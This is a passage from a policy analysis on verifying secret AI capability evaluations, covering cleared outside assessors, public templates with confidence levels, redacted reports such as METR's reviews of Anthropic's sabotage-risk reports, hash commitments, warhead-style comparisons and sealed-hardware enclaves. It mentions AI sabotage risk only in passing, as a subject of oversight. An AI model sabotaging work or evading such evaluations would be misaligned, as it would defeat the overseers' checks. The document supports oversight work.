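Every entry in the auditor's row assumes that the company opens its files. Almost no one can answer the third question, because judging a weapons test takes people who know how weapons work. Britain and France could have their own weapons scientists test an American model without seeing any American secrets. A verdict different from NNSA's would be the best outside evidence available about the quality of NNSA's test, but the two governments would very likely classify their verdicts too.

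## Ways to make a secret result checkable

Every method below keeps the test questions and the model's answers secret. In some, another cleared person reviews the questions and answers. Others use mathematics or special hardware to show that nobody has altered a record. Developers and testers have tried a few of these methods on AI models, but apparently never in a classified nuclear test of one.

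| Method | Checks it could serve | Main cost | Used for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside assessors | Released model, and part of the quality of the test | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Proposed for hacking tests |
| Fixed public template | Whether the test took place, released model | Staff time and a classification review | For open tests |
| Redacted and full reports | Match between summary and result, developer's response | Weeks of a reviewer's time | Yes, by Anthropic since 2025 |
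| Published hash | Released model, match between summary and result | Very little, plus a cleared auditor | Unclear |
| Comparison borrowed from warhead inspection | Whether a result differs from an earlier one | Working out a new procedure | No |
| Sealed hardware | Released model, match between summary and result | Legal agreements and code review | In trials in 2024 and 2026 |

### Cleared outside assessors

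On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu for changing the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA's director helps write the classified benchmark and then decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, such as delaying a harmless model or letting a dangerous one through. Companies also can't tell whether the agency treats them all alike, which gives them a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

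Liu wants federally funded research and development centres to run the tests. Universities or non-profits manage these centres. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so an AI company could not become an important customer.

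The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the full procedure. The agencies would write the benchmark, as they do now. When a company volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres, and the company would give that centre direct access. The centre would run the benchmark on isolated computers and keep the full logs and the code. It would then send its sponsor a classified report rating the model against each standard as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold". The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

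Adding "undetermined" as a possible result would let testers say that they ran out of time or couldn't get past a model's refusals, instead of recording a result that looks clean. The logs would also let an auditor see later how hard the testers had tried.

Liu estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. That is $1–5 million per evaluation in the first year, so CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for two to ten. The work would take 38 to 58 staff years, a figure Liu calls hypothetical. That is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres.

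Liu's plan follows FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine commercial cloud services before federal agencies use them. Officials then decide whether to accept the risk, as the NSA's director would under her plan. A cloud company hires and pays its own FedRAMP assessor, whereas the Defense Department would pay Liu's. Her plan would therefore protect the assessor from company pressure better than FedRAMP does, but would give less protection from government pressure.

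The Defense Department, the NSA's parent, would also assign the work and receive the report. The NSA itself sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing. Such sponsorships tend to last for decades, so a centre probably wouldn't lose its contract over one unwelcome finding, but its managers would know that the sponsor approves next year's budget.

Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". The Government Accountability Office has criticised them for weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and work that drifts beyond their mission. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost that do little harm to technical quality. This is a fair defence of the centres' competence but a weaker defence of their independence, because a sponsor that awards a contract without competition also decides alone whether to renew it.

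The proposal covers only hacking, and extending it to nuclear weapons would have a limited effect. NNSA's testers already work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which are federally funded research centres, the kind of institution Liu recommends as an outside check. But the Energy Department sponsors these laboratories, and they depend on NNSA for their money. A centre is independent of an agency only if another organisation sponsors it.

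The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a new centre under the Commerce Department, which would work on measuring and evaluating AI models and recruit from the same pool as industry. Commerce has only a consulting role in the NSA's benchmark, so its laboratory would have less of a stake in defending it. But the laboratory would need cleared staff and secure computers, which the existing centres already have, and nuclear tests would require specialists who mostly work for the Energy Department.

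Liu's assessors would also apply the benchmark without being able to change it. If the NSA had left out a kind of attack, a centre could list this as a limitation in its report, but the public would never see the report. Outsiders would learn more if the centre could publish one sentence confirming that it had tested the released version and that the company's statement matched its findings. That sentence would help with three of the five checks without revealing anything about the questions.

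### A form that every verdict must fill in

If every public verdict had to follow a template with fields for the model version, the date, the number of test items, the threshold and the testers' confidence, readers could see which details a company or agency had left out.

The invented passport office, whose engineers received two misleading sentences about a chatbot and forgery, could have published this instead:

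| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version released to the public, with its filters off |
| Date | 3 to 14 March |
| Items | 120 questions and 40 planned hours of red teaming |
| Threshold, set before the test | Eight out of ten on any topic |
| Result | Threshold reached on one topic |
| Likelihood | The model would very likely give a forger significant help |
| Confidence | Moderate, because only one specialist marked each answer |

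The form doesn't mention lamination, but readers wouldn't conclude from it that the new model was safer than the old one. Only the last three entries depend on what the testers found. An agency that considered them too sensitive could withhold them for every model and still publish the rest.

The entries on likelihood and confidence follow rules that American intelligence agencies apply to their own secret work. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts who express a probability to choose from a fixed list of terms. The list runs from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), and includes "very likely" (80–95%). Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain, such as missing or old information, and what new evidence would change their judgement. An AI tester might write that the team had only two days for testing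 or could not see the model's reasoning.

Confidence is different from likelihood because it describes the evidence behind an estimate, not the event itself. A specialist could think a model very unlikely to help a bomb-maker but have low confidence in that view after only one afternoon of testing.

The form could also mislead readers if it doesn't define its levels of confidence, as the intelligence agencies' experience shows. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their level of confidence but didn't define the levels, according to the National Intelligence University, and agencies used the term inconsistently. If NNSA and the NSA both reported "high confidence" in a test of an AI model, readers could not assume that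 they meant the same thing. A template could fix this by tying each level to what the testers did. High confidence might require two teams working separately, a test of the model without its safeguards, and proof that the questions could detect the knowledge in a model known to have it.

In 2007 US intelligence agencies used such language about nuclear secrets when they released the main judgements of a classified estimate on Iran. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by the middle of 2007. They kept the evidence secret but explained in a note, quoted in the magazine Foreknowledge (2012), that words such as "probably" and "likely" meant a better than even chance.

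Many people misread the estimate anyway. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not cover Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which continued, and readers who missed the footnote concluded that the danger had passed. A public verdict that a model is "below threshold" could mislead in the same way unless the threshold is published with it.

AI testers have used this kind of reporting only in public work. CAISI's report on Kimi K3 has confidence intervals, and STREAM includes most of the fields above. The directive already covers the NSA's analysis because the NSA is an intelligence agency, but a benchmark score may not count as analysis. The NNSA is not an intelligence agency, so it would have to adopt the rules voluntarily.

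The form would require little more than staff time and a classification review. It is less clear whether officials want it. The Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in the autumn of 2026 the administration declined to produce key documents on its testing framework, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, the group that sued for them.

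De Mooy proposes that the government publish, at a minimum, yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Officials would not have to describe any single test. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named law. In her view, classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Disclosing outcomes is easier to accept for hacking than for nuclear weapons, where the outcome could tell an amateur which model to trust. Yearly totals would avoid most of that problem, provided the government reviewed enough models that nobody could match an outcome to a particular one.

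### A redacted report and a full one

A template shows what the testers claim, but someone has to read the full report to learn whether the claim is true. The organisation can publish a redacted version and give the full one to a reviewer, who then tells the public whether the missing parts matter.

Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, read unredacted reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. In a first trial, METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted versions of a draft report. It asked for further evidence, received it in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text.

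The most detailed account is METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists the private evidence: five passages that the public can't read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where this evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers know when they are relying on METR's word. METR wrote two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

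The public report's table of contents lists an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted", a practice NNSA could easily copy. Readers don't know what the appendix contains, but they know that it exists and where it belongs. They have no such information about any nuclear results missing from Anthropic's system cards. According to a news story on Webull, an updated version of Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. The policy also lets Anthropic divide the unredacted text among several outside reviewers. That limits the damage if one of them leaks, but a reviewer who sees only one part can't notice when it contradicts another.

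These reviews can check whether the summary matches the full account and whether the developer acted. They are less useful for checking the quality of the underlying tests, because METR examined Anthropic's argument and evidence and did not run a complete assessment of its own. They would also be hard to fit into the June executive order's 30 days, since METR published its March review a month after the report it covered and its May review more than two months after.

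Anthropic chose to invite METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to hold the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not asked for an audit when Anthropic published its August report, which had one incident blacked out.

Anthropic could not produce both a full and a public report on NNSA's tests, because it doesn't have the full version. NNSA would have to write both, and its reviewer would need access to Restricted Data. GAO already produces such pairs for its audits of the weapons programme, so only the subject would be new.

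A cheaper option is to have staff sign statements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests this as a way to check that companies are obeying a hypothetical ban on some AI research, with five or more employees from different divisions regularly signing that nobody is breaking the rules. For a classified test, several cleared people at NNSA and the developer could sign that the public summary is fair and that the company has responded to the finding. The statements would reveal nothing classified, and they could be false only if every signer lied or was mistaken. Scher also describes a much more expensive precedent, the full-time inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A similar inspector at an AI company could see whether engineers had acted on NNSA's advice without needing to know the reason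 for it.

### Publishing a hash

All these methods depend on the reviewer reading the original document. If an agency rewrote its report after an embarrassing launch, a reviewer who arrived a year later might never know. A cryptographic commitment can make such a change detectable.

A hash function turns any file into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find a second file that gives the same string, so publishing the string commits the publisher to the file without showing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a company could publish such a commitment to its training data and later open it for a regulator.

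For a classified evaluation, the steps could be these:

1. Before the test, the testers put the questions, the answer key and the threshold in one file, add a long random number, and publish the file's hash.
2. The developer hashes the model's weights when it hands them over, and the testers publish that hash as the model's identifier. The developer does the same for the version it releases.
3. After the test, the testers put the result in another file with a new random number, and publish its hash the same day.
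4. Months later, a cleared auditor opens the files in a secure room, hashes them again, and compares the strings with the published ones.
5. The auditor compares the result with the company's public statement and announces whether everything matches.

The random numbers prevent guessing. The passport office's chatbot could have scored anything from 0 to 120, so without a random number, a forger could hash all 121 possible results in a fraction of a second and see which string matched. A 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to search.

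The testers can also commit to many entries at once and later reveal only one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this with a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. With 120 entries, the testers could prove the content of any one by publishing that entry and seven other strings. An official could confirm the date of a test this way while keeping the questions secret.

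The method would catch an agency that swapped in easier questions after a bad result, or a company that claimed the government had tested its released model when the two weight hashes differed. It would miss a change to the filters around the model, which are not part of the weights. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of several results and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, the testers would have to number their hashes, and the auditor would have to account for every one.

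A match shows the auditor that the record has not changed since the testers published the hash. The auditor has to find out by other means whether the record was good to begin with. Every string would still match if the passport office had forgotten to ask about lamination, or if a specialist had marked good answers as wrong or typed a false score into the file before hashing it.

Computing a hash takes very little processing power. Getting permission to publish it may be harder, because an official would have to approve the release of something derived from a classified file, and a cautious reviewer might refuse even though the hash reveals nothing. It is unclear whether any tester has published a hash of an AI result.

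A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why, could in principle do part of the auditor's work. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a design in which a developer proves that a reported score came from a particular committed model on a declared set of questions, while keeping the weights hidden. The questions are public in that design, and NNSA needs to hide them, but the same mathematics could cover secret questions too. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the model, and no proof of this kind could cover a specialist's judgement after hours of red teaming.

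### What warhead inspectors can teach

Arms control has the same difficulty. A treaty limiting the number of warheads would need inspectors to confirm that an object bound for dismantling was a real warhead, but the owner could not let them see its design. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure an object behind an "information barrier" and show only a green or a red light. Inspectors would then have had to trust the instrument, much as the public has to trust a one-sentence verdict from a classified test.

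Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check nuclear warheads without revealing their design in *Nature* in 2014. Inspectors first pick a reference warhead that they have good reason to believe is real, such as one from a deployed missile. They then test whether other objects are identical to it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to a grid of detectors, and dense parts let fewer neutrons through. The resulting picture would reveal the design, so the owner loads the detectors in advance, out of the inspectors' sight, with the negative of the picture.

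Suppose a real warhead lets 200 neutrons through at one point and 700 at another. The owner preloads the detectors at those points with counts of 800 and 300. After the measurement, every detector reads about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 350 neutrons through at the first point, that detector reads about 1,150. Chance normally shifts a count of 1,000 by only about 32, so the difference stands out.

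An owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors that are supposed to be identical, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes with the reference and which with the object under test. An owner who had tailored one set to the fake would have a one in two chance of being caught in each round. Over ten rounds, the chance of never being caught falls to one in 1,024. Researchers tried a version of the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty uses it.

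The comparison with warhead inspection only partly fits AI. Inspectors want to know whether two objects are the same, which an ordinary hash of the weights can show for models. NNSA wants to know how much a model can help someone, and there is no reference model that everyone agrees is safe to compare it with. The roles also differ. A warhead's owner knows the secret and has a motive to cheat. In a nuclear test of an AI model, NNSA knows the secret, a company owns the model, and the public is in the inspectors' position but has no representative present.

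The trick with the negative could still help show changes over time. For each of its twelve topics, the passport office could subtract the old model's score from ten, the number of questions, and add the new model's score. An unchanged topic would get 10. Lamination, where the score rose from two to nine, would get 17, and the other eleven topics would average 9. If the office published the twelve numbers in random order, the engineers would see that the model had become weaker overall and much stronger in one topic, but not which one. This would be a better summary, but it wouldn't be a proof, because the engineers would have to trust the office's arithmetic.

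Like a hash, the warhead method can't show that the reference was valid. If the inspectors picked a fake as the reference, every identical fake would pass.

### Sealed hardware and the OpenMined partnership

On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for computing on data that its owners won't share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two would study how to test AI models when the model, the data or the questions have to stay confidential for reasons such as national security.

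*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates OpenMined's software. Google, OpenMined, Singapore's AI safety institute and two non-profits took part, but CAISI did not. The participants' problem was that a company won't hand over its model's weights, and a tester who sends questions to the company's servers can't be sure the questions will stay out of the next model's training data.

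They put both into an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of all the software running inside. A test then goes as follows:

1. One party rents the machine, which gives it the power to switch the machine off but no other privilege.
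2. Both parties ask for the signed hash and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, each with the code to run them.
4. Each reads the other's code, with trade secrets blacked out. The hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and gives the result to whichever party they have chosen, or to both.

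In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a sample of five questions. In 2026 the testers used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model. They drew their questions from a reserve that no model had processed, and the topics included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI, judged the answers. Trask and colleagues report that the test worked, but don't publish the model's scores.

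An evaluator who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to work together to cheat. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Google also could not replace all of its own code with open versions, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect everything. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, and they found the legal agreements and code review a much bigger burden than the slowdown.

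In a classified test, this kind of hardware would mainly help establish which model the government tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such hardware could verify that a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model to the testers. A developer could then show that the weights in the enclave were the ones it released, and NNSA would not need a copy. Even with strong encryption, the enclave would still have to sit inside a system accredited for nuclear secrets.

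The score that leaves the enclave may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues explain enclaves with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. Each types a bank balance into a sealed machine, which tells them who has more and then deletes the numbers. NNSA could use an enclave the same way, to compare a secret score with a secret threshold and release only a signed statement of which was higher. The signature would show that nobody had edited the statement, though readers would still have to trust NNSA that the questions and the threshold were sensible.

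CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is much more limited. It covers research that CAISI expects to use for voluntary standards. CAISI's announcement gives AI's effects on workers and productivity as examples of what those standards might help measure.
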